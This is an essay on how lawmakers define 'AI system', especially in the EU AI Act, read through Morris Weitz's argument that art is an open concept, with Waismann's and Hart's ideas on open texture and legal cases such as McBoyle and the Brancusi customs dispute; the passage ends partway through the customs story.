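# Open Concepts and the Legal Definition of an AI System

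## What a legal definition of AI does and how it can fail

Legislators who want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to state which computer systems their rules cover. Most do this with a definition of a sentence or two near the start of the statute. The best-known one is in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. It has seven elements, including some degree of autonomy and an ability to infer outputs from inputs. Such definitions have proved hard to write because researchers have never agreed on what AI is, the techniques called AI change every few years, and a lot of ordinary software does a little of what the impressive systems do. Philosophers had a similar difficulty with art long before. Morris Weitz argued in 1956 that no list of conditions captures what art is, because new works keep forcing new decisions about the word. Legislators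 still have to decide what their definition covers, because companies and courts need to know whether the law applies.

### The definition as a switch

People who build, sell or use a system may have duties under an AI law only if the system meets the law's definition of AI. The European Commission states in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that the AI Act applies only to systems that fulfil the Act's definition.

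The word "may" matters here, because the Act has further switches behind the definition. Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. Article 6 picks out "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and attaches heavy duties of testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 50 requires transparency, for instance telling people that they are talking to a machine. A system can pass the definition and trip none of these, and the Commission expects that to be the normal case: the "vast majority" of AI systems, it writes, will carry no requirements under the Act. (General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath today's chatbots, have a separate chapter of their own.)

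If an AI system also falls under the Act's prohibitions or its high-risk or transparency rules, breaches can bring large fines. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, gives the maximum as 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for breaches of the other rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

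Because the definition is applied before the Act's later categories, wrongly excluding a harmful program is worse than wrongly including a harmless one. The later categories will usually exclude the harmless program, costing its owner little beyond a lawyer's fee, but they can't bring back a harmful program that the definition has left out. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, still thinks the boundary may not matter much in practice, because the uses that the Act regulates heavily tend to need sophisticated technology that is plainly AI. Outside those uses, it considers the question "largely academic". That is a fair point about most software, but it fails where a simple method does a regulated job, and some of those jobs, such as lending, affect many people.

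### Conditions, reports and stipulations

Two terms from logic help in analyzing definitions. A necessary condition is a feature a thing must have to fall under a concept, and a sufficient condition is a feature, or set of features, that is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) uses the example of Cockneys, who by tradition are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a church in the City of London. Being born within earshot of the bells is therefore both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Being born in England is necessary but not sufficient, and being born next door to the church is sufficient but not necessary.

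Definitions also differ in purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which report how people already use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning with no commitment to earlier use. A dictionary entry for "fish" that left out eels would be a mistake, but a fisheries act can include lobsters without error because its drafters are stating how they will use the word.

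A statutory definition stipulates what counts as AI for the purposes of a law. One can reasonably object that it draws the line in a place that serves the law's purpose badly, but the objection that a covered system "isn't really AI" is weak.

Legislators rarely stipulate a meaning from scratch, though. They keep the familiar word because readers roughly know what it means, so their work resembles what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means respecting the central uses of a term and deciding the rest. The test of an explication is whether it gives a "good thing to mean" by the word for the purpose at hand. By that test, a definition of AI that left out chatbots would be hard to defend, but one that left out chess programs might be fine, depending on what the law is meant to prevent.

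### How legislators have defined AI so far

For *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Wayne Law Review*, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel collected one hundred documents from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and coded by hand the words each one uses to define AI. Thirty-two of the documents contain no definition.

The sample mixes binding laws with national strategies, voluntary codes, official guidance and summit declarations, so that figure is not a count of statutes. Weitzel set out to include only policies that governments had enacted or adopted, but his appendix also lists bills, including California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed. He gathered the sample from news reports, tracking services, law-firm alerts and think tanks, and does not claim it is complete. Many of the thirty-two are nonbinding documents, such as the Bletchley and Seoul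 declarations from international summits on AI safety, which can do without a definition because nobody's legal duties depend on them.

Some binding rules also do without a definition of AI, although an essay in The Conversation, written while regulators still had none, warned that laws and policies "simply will not operate without one". Weitzel finds no definition in China's 2023 measures on generative AI, whose drafters instead described the service as offering generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. New Zealand's charter on government algorithms also has no technical definition, and its signatories promise to concentrate on algorithms with a high risk of unintended consequences. UNESCO declined to give a single definition, saying it would have to change as the technology did.

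No element appears in all of the documents that define AI. Weitzel finds the most common, autonomy or decision-making, in fifty-four. Forty-eight specify what the AI runs on, nearly always a machine or an "engineered" system. Forty-six mention learning or adapting, forty-two the production of outputs, and thirty-six some resemblance to human intelligence or ability. Thirty-one mention inference, the element the European definition relies on most. Only seventeen name a technique such as neural networks or statistical modelling.

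Weitzel estimates that about a quarter of the jurisdictions have definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. That figure depends on how he reads each text, and his readings are less reliable than his counts. For example, he writes that the AI Act would probably cover a pocket calculator without an exemption in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation. But the sentence he then quotes comes from a British bill reprinted in his appendix. The actual recital exempts systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", which is a different and awkward test.

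### Four ways to fail

A restaurant sign reading "No large dogs" clearly excludes a Great Dane and allows a chihuahua, but it is unclear whether it excludes a spaniel. "Large" is a vague word and the spaniel is a borderline case, one on which people who know all the facts can still disagree. Linklaters describes the AI Act's definition in much the same way. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is certainly an AI system and the old arcade game Frogger certainly is not, but there is no clear line where a very complex program stops being traditional software.

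The owner now changes the sign to "No dogs allowed". The new sign is clear but sometimes gives the wrong result. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) builds an account of legal rules around this kind of failure. On this account, a rule is a generalisation with a justification behind it, and in particular cases the two can support different results. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive, but some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some forty-year-olds are not. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which its purpose does not require. It is also under-inclusive because it lets in bears and pigs, which its purpose would exclude. For Schauer, the sign is a rule because people follow it even in these cases. A waiter who always decided by the sign's purpose instead would be treating it as a rule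 of thumb.

The two errors are not equally easy to repair. Schauer observes that a police officer or judge who lets the guide dog in seems to claim less authority than one who stretches "dogs" to cover bears. He adds that this impression depends on how one weighs wrongful uses of official power against wrongful failures to use it. If he is right, a regulator can ignore a spreadsheet that a definition covers by accident, but will struggle to act against a dangerous system that the definition leaves out. Weitzel advises choosing the direction of error on purpose. A definition would be over-inclusive for autonomous weapons, where developers might engineer their way around a narrow one, and under-inclusive for something like telemarketing, where the stakes are lower and compliance costs would fall on every small developer.

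Whether a definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on the purpose one has in mind. Weitzel calls a definition over-inclusive when it captures systems that are not powerful. But the stated aims of the AI Act include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and a weak program can do a lot of damage to them.

Then a customer walks in with a robot dog. The owner never thought about robots, and it is not obvious whether the sign covers one. Philosophers call the possibility of such cases open texture. Schauer points out that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may misfire in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when writing it. An unforeseen case can also defeat a rule whose wording is clear. Weitzel imagines a law on abusive images that defines AI by the image-generating method common in 2018, the generative adversarial network. By 2024 most image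 generators used a different method, diffusion, so the law would clearly not cover them. The problem in both cases is that nobody decided whether the rule should cover the new case.

A restaurant owner who replaces a vague rule about dogs with "No dogs over 20 kilograms" makes the rule clear but nearly arbitrary, since it admits a dog of 19.9 kilograms and excludes one of 20.1. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) calls such rules "bumpy" because a small change in the input sometimes changes the outcome dramatically and sometimes not at all. His main example is reckless killing, where the law divides a continuous scale of recklessness into manslaughter and murder, so a slightly misplaced line can add decades to someone's prison sentence. Under a "smooth" rule, gradual changes in the input bring gradual changes in the outcome, so a similar mistake does only slight harm. A definition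 of AI is very bumpy if it determines whether a whole body of duties applies.

### Seven test systems

These failures are easier to see in actual software. Seven systems, most of them ordinary, test a definition of AI in different ways.

| | System | How it reaches its output | Likely AI Act category, if it counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits spreadsheet | Staff type in fixed formulas | High-risk if it decides who is eligible |
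| 2 | Expert system for medical diagnosis | Applies if-then rules that programmers wrote down from doctors' knowledge | High-risk where it needs outside certification as a medical device |
| 3 | Chess program | Searches possible moves and rates positions with a hand-written scoring function | None |
| 4 | Credit scorer, logistic regression | Applies a simple statistical formula fitted to past loans | High-risk |
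| 5 | Credit scorer, neural network | Applies a large layered formula fitted to past loans | High-risk |
| 6 | Tax calculator | Applies fixed rules that an AI coding model wrote | Probably none |
| 7 | General-purpose chatbot that can act through software tools | Runs a large model trained on text, which can also send e-mails or run code | Transparency, and more depending on use |

The tax calculator is a borderline case, like the robot dog. Once finished, it doesn't learn or infer anything; it multiplies income by rates like any other tax program. But its rules were not defined solely by natural persons, and the recital exempts only systems whose rules were. A human programmer could write the same code line for line and get a different legal answer. Everyone agrees that the chatbot is AI, but it is hard to classify because it has no fixed job.

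The two credit scorers belong together because they do the same job by different methods. Each takes an applicant's details and returns a probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Logistic regression does it with one formula,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)),

in which the x's are facts about the applicant and the b's are weights that the lender's software fits to past loans. Say, with invented figures, that b₀ is −3 and each missed payment adds 0.8. An applicant with a clean record then has a 5% chance of default and one with two missed payments about 20%. The neural network passes the same facts through intermediate layers of similar small formulas, often with thousands of weights. It can pick up patterns the single formula misses, and it is much harder to explain to the person it turns down.

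That person may well not care which of the two the bank used. A definition that covers the network but not the regression is under-inclusive if the law is meant to protect applicants from unfair refusals, but it may be about right if the law is meant to control systems whose workings nobody can follow.

Lending is also where Linklaters' reassurance fails. The law firm William Fry, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, reports that an AI system that scores a person's credit is high-risk whatever else it does. Whether a credit scorer carries the high-risk duties therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is an AI system. The EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), from the European banks' trade association and other financial industry bodies, describes credit scores as mostly the product of traditional techniques such as logistic regression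 and decision trees. The industry had an interest in stressing how simple its tools are, but the description is believable. There is also no natural mathematical boundary between simple scorers and complex ones. A logistic regression is a neural network with no intermediate layers, and a lender can turn it into a more complex network by adding small formulas one at a time.

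## Weitz's argument that art is an open concept

The American philosopher of art Morris Weitz defined art in his 1950 book *Philosophy of the Arts* as "an organic complex or integration of expressive elements embodied in a sensuous medium" (quoted in Bresnahan, 2014, *Morris Weitz*). In *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956), he argued that every definition of art had to fail, including his own. Whiting, in *Margaret Macdonald on the Definition of Art*, attributes much of this change to a 1951 review of the book by the British philosopher Margaret Macdonald. Macdonald objected that the definition is false if read literally, since a symphony has little in common with a grasshopper, and that if read more loosely it is a tautology that doesn't help us tell which things are art. Whiting shows that Macdonald had also published the main claims that made Weitz famous before he did. Weitz's version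 is much fuller, though, and it is the one that later philosophers attacked.

### Five theories that left something out

Weitz begins with the traditional aim of philosophers of art, which was to state the necessary and sufficient properties of art. Such a statement is a "real definition". It describes what art is, so it can be wrong in a way that a statute's stipulated definition cannot. Weitz examines five such definitions.

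The English critics Clive Bell and Roger Fry held that the essence of painting, and by extension of all art, is "significant form", meaning arrangements of line, colour and volume that stir a special response in the viewer. Their theory leaves out what a picture depicts. It is also circular, because they explain significant form partly by the response to significant form. Tolstoy held that art is essentially the expression of emotion in a public medium such as stone or words. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce treated art as a kind of knowledge in the artist's mind that comes before concepts. His theory leaves out art's physical side, which is a serious omission for architecture. Weitz's own earlier theory, that an artwork is a whole whose parts all act on one another, also fits many things in nature.

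The American philosopher DeWitt Parker argued that single-property definitions of art fail because the property either also occurs outside art or leaves out something essential. He proposed a definition with three conditions instead: satisfaction through the imagination, social significance and harmony. He claimed that only works of art meet all three. Weitz finds this the most interesting of the five theories, but he doubts that the satisfactions art gives are imaginary. A legislator who adds elements to a definition until it covers only the right systems is following Parker's reasoning.

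Weitz also asks what evidence could confirm or refute the claim that art is significant form. He finds no hint of any, and he wonders whether the theories are really proposals for using the word "art" in a new way.

Others had already made these complaints, as Weitz admits, and they show only that five attempts at a theory of art failed. He wanted to show that any further attempt must fail too, because such a theory is "logically impossible and not merely factually difficult".

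### Games and the next novel

Instead of asking "What is art?", Weitz asks what sort of concept "art" is, and he looks for the answer in how people use the word. His model is a passage about games in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein tells his readers to look at whether all games share something rather than assume that they must. Card games are like board games in some ways and unlike them in others. Some games are not amusing, and some have no winner. What connects them is a network of overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein calls "family resemblances" because build, eye colour and gait recur in a similar way among the members of a family. If you ask people what a game is, they describe a few and add that these and similar things are games, and Wittgenstein thinks they know no more than that.

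Weitz argues that the same is true of art. If we look at the things people call art, we find strands of similarity but no property that all of them share.

Weitz calls a concept open if someone can imagine or produce a case that would call for a decision either to extend the concept to that case or to close the concept and invent another for the new case. A concept is closed if one can state necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. He says this happens outside logic and mathematics only when people close a concept arbitrarily by stipulating its range.

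His main example is the novel. Suppose critics accept works A, B, C, ..., N as novels, and then work N+1 appears. Like the others, it tells a fictional story with characters and dialogue, but it has no regular time-sequence or includes real newspaper reports. Weitz denies the traditional view that one settles whether it is a novel by checking it against defining properties. B differed from A in some respects when critics accepted it, and C differed from both. Critics can know everything about the new book and still have to decide whether it is similar enough to the others.

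Weitz thinks the same is true of whether a collage is a painting, and of art as a whole. Sometimes people decide not to extend an existing concept and add a new word instead. For example, someone may say of a hanging construction that moves in the air, "It's not a sculpture, it's a mobile".

Weitz therefore concludes, in a passage people often quote, that the adventurous character of art, with its constant changes and new creations, makes it logically impossible "to ensure any set of defining properties". He admits that we could choose to close the concept, but says this would be ludicrous because it would shut out the conditions of creativity.

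### Greek tragedy

Weitz accepts closed concepts when someone draws their boundaries "for a special purpose". "Tragedy" is open, since a playwright might write one tomorrow with no hero. "Extant Greek tragedy" is closed, because the set of plays is fixed and a critic can read them and list what they have in common. Aristotle's definition of tragedy doesn't fit every surviving play by Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides, so it is mistaken as an account of that closed class, but an account of that kind could be correct. The more serious mistake is to present an accurate description of a chosen class of plays as the definition of tragedy in general.

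The concept of extant Greek tragedy is closed because the critic has deliberately drawn a boundary around it and the ancient Greeks no longer write plays, though a lost one might still turn up on a papyrus. People who draft laws can draw a boundary around the concept of an AI system, but they can't stop developers from writing new software.

### Recognising art and praising it

Weitz argues that people can pick out artworks without a definition of art, by using what he calls "criteria of recognition". Most things that people describe as works of art are artefacts, made with skill and imagination, that present certain elements and relations in a public medium such as wood, sounds or words. To show that a thing can lack any one of these features and still be art, he calls something a work of art while denying that it has one of them, and asks whether the sentence makes sense. A work of art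 might come about by accident, when the artist spilled the paint, or exist only in somebody's mind. It needn't even be an artefact, because one can sensibly say "This piece of driftwood is a lovely piece of sculpture." But nobody would call a thing art if it had none of the features.

That last remark implies that having at least one feature on the list is a necessary condition for being art, though a weak one, which Weitz doesn't seem to notice. He could reply that the list can grow, so the condition is never final. Berys Gaut later developed a similar idea into a "cluster" account of art with ten criteria.

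People use the word "art" both to describe, as they use "chair", and to praise, as they use "good". Weitz thinks many famous theories of art come from confusing these uses. Critics who believe that a successful harmony of elements makes art good may refuse to call anything without it art, which turns a standard for good art into a requirement for being art. He calls the results "honorific definitions". They fail as definitions, but he values them because each gives reasons for attending to something that people had neglected. Bell was wrong about art in general, but he had good reasons for directing viewers back to line and colour at a time when they cared mostly about the story in a picture.

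### Looking for a common feature

Weitz presents this as one case, but it contains two arguments that need different evidence. The first is that no set of properties belongs to all the things people call art and to nothing else. The second is that new works keep coming, so any set of conditions that fits today may fail tomorrow. Either could be right without the other. Existing artworks might have no common feature even if people had stopped making art in 1900, and if they did all share one, the next artwork might still lack it.

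Weitz slides from one to the other when he writes that the basic resemblance between games and art is their "open texture". McFee (2019) points out in *What Ever Happened to Anti-Essentialism?* that the phrase comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, and that Weitz takes over Waismann's conclusion without arguing for it.

As part of his survey, Weitz says that philosophers have been trying to define art since Plato and are no nearer to a definition. Volt (2002), in *Doing Justice to Traditional Aesthetic Theories*, doubts that the theorists Weitz lists were all looking for the same thing. Tolstoy counted a boy's story about meeting a wolf as art, but not Wagner's newer operas. This makes sense as an attempt to reform taste, but not as a report on how people use the word. Croce wrote that the limits of art are "empirical and impossible to define". If Volt is right, the record contains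 fewer failed definitions than Weitz supposed and is weaker evidence that nobody can define art. It still fits Weitz's idea that theories of art are recommendations.

The most influential objection came from Mandelbaum (1965), in *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts*. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards, lays them out in piles and turns them over one by one may look just like a person playing solitaire, but be telling fortunes. An angry fight between two boys may look a lot like a wrestling match. If resemblance alone decided what counts as a game, the fortune-telling and the fight should both count.

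Mandelbaum traces the mistake to the metaphor of family resemblance. Strangers may have the same jaw and curly hair, but that is not literally a family resemblance unless they share ancestry, which no photograph shows. Games might likewise have something in common that no rule book mentions, such as the power to absorb players or spectators in something of no practical use. Artworks might have in common a relation between the object, its maker and an audience. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that there must be such a feature. He argues that Wittgenstein looked only at surface features, and that Weitz and others who adopted the idea cannot assume that a common feature of art would be on the surface.

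Many philosophers took up this suggestion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* describes a group of modern definitions that rely on art's institutions and its relations to art history. Kaufman (2007), in *Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of 'Art'*, gives what is probably the best reply to them. Art's relations to human institutions have varied as much as its appearance. Before modern galleries and critics existed, artists worked for the church, the crown, the landed aristocracy and merchants, and none of these conferred the status of art on anything. Today's relations may not last either. A defender of relational definitions may answer that present institutions decide what counts as art for every period, but then an archaic Greek statue becomes something like Marcel Duchamp's urinal, an object made for another purpose that became art much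 later.

Kaufman also observes that resemblance need not be visible. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Box* looks like an ordinary carton, yet it may resemble other artworks in the place it has among human practices. Purpose likewise distinguishes fortune-telling from solitaire, though the two look alike.

Once any kind of similarity may count, however, somebody has to say which kinds do. Carroll (2011), in *Art in an Expanded Field*, objects that everything resembles everything else in some respect. Heinrich von Kleist's novella *The Marquise of O* and the *Berliner Zeitung* are both in German, but that doesn't make the newspaper a work of art. Carroll thinks that specifying the respects that matter looks like a return to defining conditions. Erler (2006), in *Dickie's Institutional Theory and the "Openness" of the Concept of Art*, defends Weitz by pointing out that he expressly allowed aestheticians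 to "lay down similarity conditions". Erler is right, and a list of relevant similarities isn't a definition, because a work can have some of them and lack others. But Carroll's complaint still stands in one respect, because Weitz never explains how to choose the original examples or the ways in which new works should resemble them.

How much of the survey argument survives depends on which claim Weitz wanted it to support. McFee distinguishes the modest claim that artworks need not have anything in common from the bold claim that they don't. Wittgenstein's argument supports the modest one. He was answering people who insist that games must share something because they share a name, and he used the image of a rope to show why that doesn't follow. Overlapping threads make a single rope even though threads at opposite ends never touch. Weitz asserted the bold claim, which neither the rope nor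 the games can establish.

The modest claim that people can apply the word "art" without a definition still matters. McFee retells William Kennick's example of someone sent into a huge warehouse of pictures, boats, hymn scores, furniture, postage stamps and trees to bring out all the works of art. The person would do reasonably well with no definition, but would have little idea what to look for if told to bring out everything with significant form. If somebody did find a correct definition, it would not be what had guided people until then. McFee says of the word "sport" that a person who learned a perfect definition on Thursday would still have understood the word on Wednesday.

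### New works under old definitions

Carroll lays out the novelty argument as a short proof: art is constantly open to innovation, nothing constantly open to innovation can have necessary and sufficient conditions, and so art has none. He objects that the first premise is parochial, since for long stretches of Chinese art and of the European Middle Ages nobody thought innovation essential. He also thinks that "art" changes its meaning during the argument. The practice of art is open to innovation, but definitions of art are usually about individual works, and a work such as Samuel Richardson's novel *Clarissa* will not change.

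Weitz could answer both points. His argument requires only that surprising works can appear, whether or not a given culture admires them. And although each finished work stays as it is, the class of artworks can always gain new members, which is enough to raise the question of whether something belongs to it.

The second premise is false because, as Mandelbaum had already seen, a concept can cover a new kind of instance without being extended. Someone could have defined "representational painting" when such paintings showed only myths and religious scenes, and the definition would have fitted later still lifes and interiors, because what matters is that the painting depicts something. There is also no reason to think that a careful definition of art written before the invention of the camera would have excluded photography. Mandelbaum concedes that some definitions would have, but this does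 not show that novelty and definition are logically incompatible, as Weitz claimed.

The part of Weitz's argument that remains is a claim about what anyone can know in advance. McFee notices that Weitz wrote only that we cannot "ensure" a set of defining properties, which leaves room for there being one. Before the camera, nobody could have known which careful definition of art would classify photography correctly. Mandelbaum suggests that if all photographers had worked like the ones who take passport pictures, even the defenders of open concepts would hardly have wanted to call photography an art. The right answer depended on what people went on to do with cameras, which somebody writing a definition in 1800 had no way of finding out.

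Weitz's argument is also less specific to art than he suggests. By his definition nearly every concept outside mathematics is open, including "chair", since one can always imagine a puzzling case. Artists, unlike chair-makers, produce puzzling cases on purpose, so we have to decide more often whether to extend the concept. Weitz may have seen the need for finer distinctions himself. Whiting reports that in the 1970s he divided open concepts into the perennially flexible, such as art, the perennially debatable, such as tragedy, and the irreducibly vague.

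The philosopher George Dickie, who began defending a definition of art in 1969, criticised Weitz's inference from the openness of art's sub-concepts to the openness of art. Nearly all of Weitz's examples are sub-concepts, such as the novel and sculpture, and he merely adds that he thinks the same is true of art itself. But a class can have a fixed condition for membership even if its sub-classes are open. A club can keep inventing new grades of membership, and its members can argue over who belongs in each, while everyone who pays the subscription, and no one else, is a member. Likewise, critics could disagree about whether a mobile is a sculpture without doubting that it is art. According to the French study *La nouvelle théorie institutionnelle de l'art*, Dickie also held that all artworks share at least one minimal property, being artefacts.

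The obvious counterexample, Weitz's driftwood, is weak. Erler thinks that people call driftwood art only as a compliment, as they might call a friend's cake a work of art. It would be hard for Weitz to disagree, because he himself distinguished using "art" to describe from using it to praise.

Weitz has a better reply, based on the rest of Dickie's definition. In the final version, from 1984, artworks are artefacts of a kind that people make to show to "an artworld public". The artworld is the loose institution of artists, critics, curators and audiences. This wording never has to change, but what it covers depends on what the artworld takes up. Dickie accepted that with a slightly different history the artworld might have included dog shows. Erler imagines a decadent future in which it embraces Jerry Springer's television talk shows, which would then be art by Dickie's definition. So Dickie's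 definition is closed, but people still make the same open-ended decisions about what belongs to the artworld.

Weitz complains that closing the concept would stifle creativity, but artists don't need a critic's permission to make things. In 1917 the Society of Independent Artists in New York refused to show Duchamp's urinal, *Fountain*, and it still became one of the most influential works of the century. Erler suggests that people could have kept "artwork" for things that tend to give an aesthetic experience and called Duchamp's "readymades", his exhibits of ordinary objects, intellectual jokes. The similarities between *Fountain* and older art are reasons to extend the word, but they don't compel anyone to. Weitz can hardly object, since his own account of open concepts allows people to close the old concept and invent a new one. He went too far in calling it "ludicrous" to close the concept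 of art, though he can still argue that the choice affects museums and which works critics consider, and that whoever closes the concept should give a reason for putting the boundary there.

### What openness costs a definition

Many later philosophers compromised. They thought Weitz hadn't shown that a definition of art is impossible, but that an acceptable one had to leave room for whatever artists might do next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* says a definition should include avant-garde, future and merely possible art, such as extraterrestrial art. *Weitz's Legacy* argues that the compromise concedes too much, because art is not open in the way Weitz thought. It also argues that by accepting Weitz's view of openness, philosophers became needlessly pessimistic about finding a thoroughly informative definition.

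That diagnosis has good support, some of it from people friendlier to Weitz. Kaufman complains that recent definitions avoid mentioning any substantial property of artworks. One of his examples is the American philosopher Jerrold Levinson's definition, which says roughly that an artwork is a thing someone seriously intends to be regarded in the way earlier artworks were correctly regarded. Kaufman remarks that this is hardly an epiphany. Erler finds Dickie's definition uninformative too, and blames the wish to accommodate openness.

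An informative definition of art has to name features, and the readymades lack nearly every feature that anyone would have named in 1900. Such a definition must either exclude them, as the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley was prepared to do, or identify something substantial that a urinal in a gallery has in common with a Rembrandt. No proposal of the second kind has won general agreement. So far, definitions have mostly become safer against surprising new works by becoming less informative. Bell told gallery visitors what to look for, but the readymades were a problem for his definition. Levinson's definition can accommodate the readymades, but visitors who didn't already know which things are art couldn't use it to identify an artwork.

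## What happens when a law uses an open concept

Weitz accepted that people can close a concept for a special purpose, as legislators do when they define AI in a statute, so his argument gives them no reason to stop. It does raise the question of how firmly a definition can close a concept. Weitz said little about this, but Friedrich Waismann, from whom he borrowed the phrase "open texture," said more.

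### Cats, gold and mothers

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian who had worked closely with Wittgenstein in Vienna, used the phrase "open texture" in his paper "Verifiability" (1945). His German expression meant the "porosity" of concepts, and the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English version, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann was arguing against phenomenalists, who thought that any statement about a material object could be translated into statements about what people see, hear and touch. Such a translation needs a complete definition of each word, and he denied that words for ordinary things have one. Suppose you see a cat next door, stroke it and hear it purr, but it later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. You could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and the meaning of "cat" doesn't determine which is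 correct.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People use "heap" and "pink" in a fluctuating way, so those words are vague already. They use "gold" quite exactly, but chemists might one day find a substance that passes every existing test for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation. More accurate rules can remove vagueness. For instance, a builders' association could agree that a heap of sand weighs at least a tonne. Rules can't remove open texture, because whoever wrote them would have to foresee every circumstance in which somebody might use the word. Waismann concluded that definitions of such words are always "corrigible or emendable", and Weitz's account of an open concept uses the same two adjectives.

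The word "mother" is an example of an open concept in law. Until doctors could implant an embryo made from a donated egg, the woman who provided the egg was also the woman who carried the child. Once these could be two women, the meaning of the word did not settle which one was the mother. The British Parliament decided the question in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which makes the woman who carries the child the legal mother.

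Waismann's cat is hypothetical, though, and almost every word for a thing or a substance has some open texture without causing trouble. A legislator needs to know how often unforeseen cases will arise and how much will depend on them. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries. This matters for law because courts often draw boundaries without a definition, by deciding one case and following that decision in the next.

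### Vehicles in the park

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied similar ideas to statutes. In "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958) he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In those cases judges cannot deduce the answer from the rule and have to choose one.

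In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adopted Waismann's phrase "open texture" and gave two reasons why better drafting won't remove the penumbra. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they don't know exactly what they want. A council that bans vehicles is thinking of cars and wants peace and quiet. It won't have considered how much quiet it would give up for children's pleasure until a child turns up with an electric toy car.

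Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in 1958 that a rule's purpose matters even in core cases. He imagined local patriots mounting a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful whether the ban on vehicles should cover it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning dozes off upright in his seat. Another man arrives with a blanket and pillow and settles down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The rule's wording covers only the passenger, although its purpose is to stop people from doing what the second man did.

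Fuller's approach works well when everyone knows a law's purpose and that purpose settles the case, as with the memorial truck, which disturbs nobody. It works less well for the toy car because, on Hart's account, the council hasn't finished working out its purpose. Among the seven test systems, the two credit scorers are like Fuller's cases if the aim is to protect loan applicants, since that purpose covers both. The tax calculator is more like the toy car. The AI Act aims both to protect people from harmful systems and to support innovation, and an official can't tell from either aim whether fixed tax rules need different treatment because a model wrote them.

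### Replacing one word with several

Drafters who find "vehicle" too uncertain can define it. Congress has done so for federal statutes in general, where a vehicle includes any artificial contrivance "capable of being used, as a means of transportation on land". Roller skates are vehicles under this definition, but people can still argue about whether Fuller's truck, a working truck on a pedestal, is "capable of being used" for transport.

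In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar definition. A 1919 federal law against moving stolen motor vehicles across state lines covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle was convicted under it for moving a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, but the Court reversed his conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that "vehicle" made people think of something that moves on land, and that people should have fair warning of what a criminal law covers. The law used the word "vehicle" to define "motor vehicle", so the definition left it unclear whether an aeroplane counted.

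Defining a word is therefore worthwhile only if the words in the definition are easier to apply to the cases that come up. Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. Under this definition, instead of asking whether the benefits spreadsheet is intelligent, officials must ask whether it makes a decision when it prints "not eligible", which isn't obviously easier.

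### A bronze bird at customs

American judges once closed the concept of sculpture by defining it, and then had to deal with a sculptor whose work didn't fit the definition. In 1926 Constantin Brancusi, a Romanian working in Paris, sent a polished bronze called *Bird in Space* to New York for an exhibition organised by Duchamp. It was about four and a half feet high, slender and gently curved, with no head, feet or feathers. Giry (2002), in *An Odd Bird*, quotes one of the people customs officials consulted: "If that's art, hereafter I'm a bricklayer." MoMA's *But Is It Art?* (2014) reports that the officials classified it under "Kitchen Utensils and Hospital Supplies", although the later court opinion mentions only a general paragraph on metal goods. The officials charged duty at 40% of its value.

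Paragraph 1704 of the Tariff Act of 1922 exempted original sculptures from import duty if they were the work of professional sculptors, had no more than two replicas, and were not articles of utility. It did not require them to resemble anything.

That requirement came from judges. In *United States v. Olivotti* (1916), Judge Smith had to decide whether a marble font and two marble seats were works of art, taxed at 15%, or manufactured marble, taxed at 45%. Relying on two dictionaries and earlier cases, he defined sculpture as the art of carving or modelling "imitations of natural objects, chiefly the human form". The font was a plain basin on a tapering column, which a sculptor had copied from one in an Italian church. Smith accepted that it was artistic and beautiful, but held that it wasn't sculpture because, apart from some incidental carved leaves, it imitated nothing. The lions' heads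 on the arm rests didn't make the seats sculpture either.

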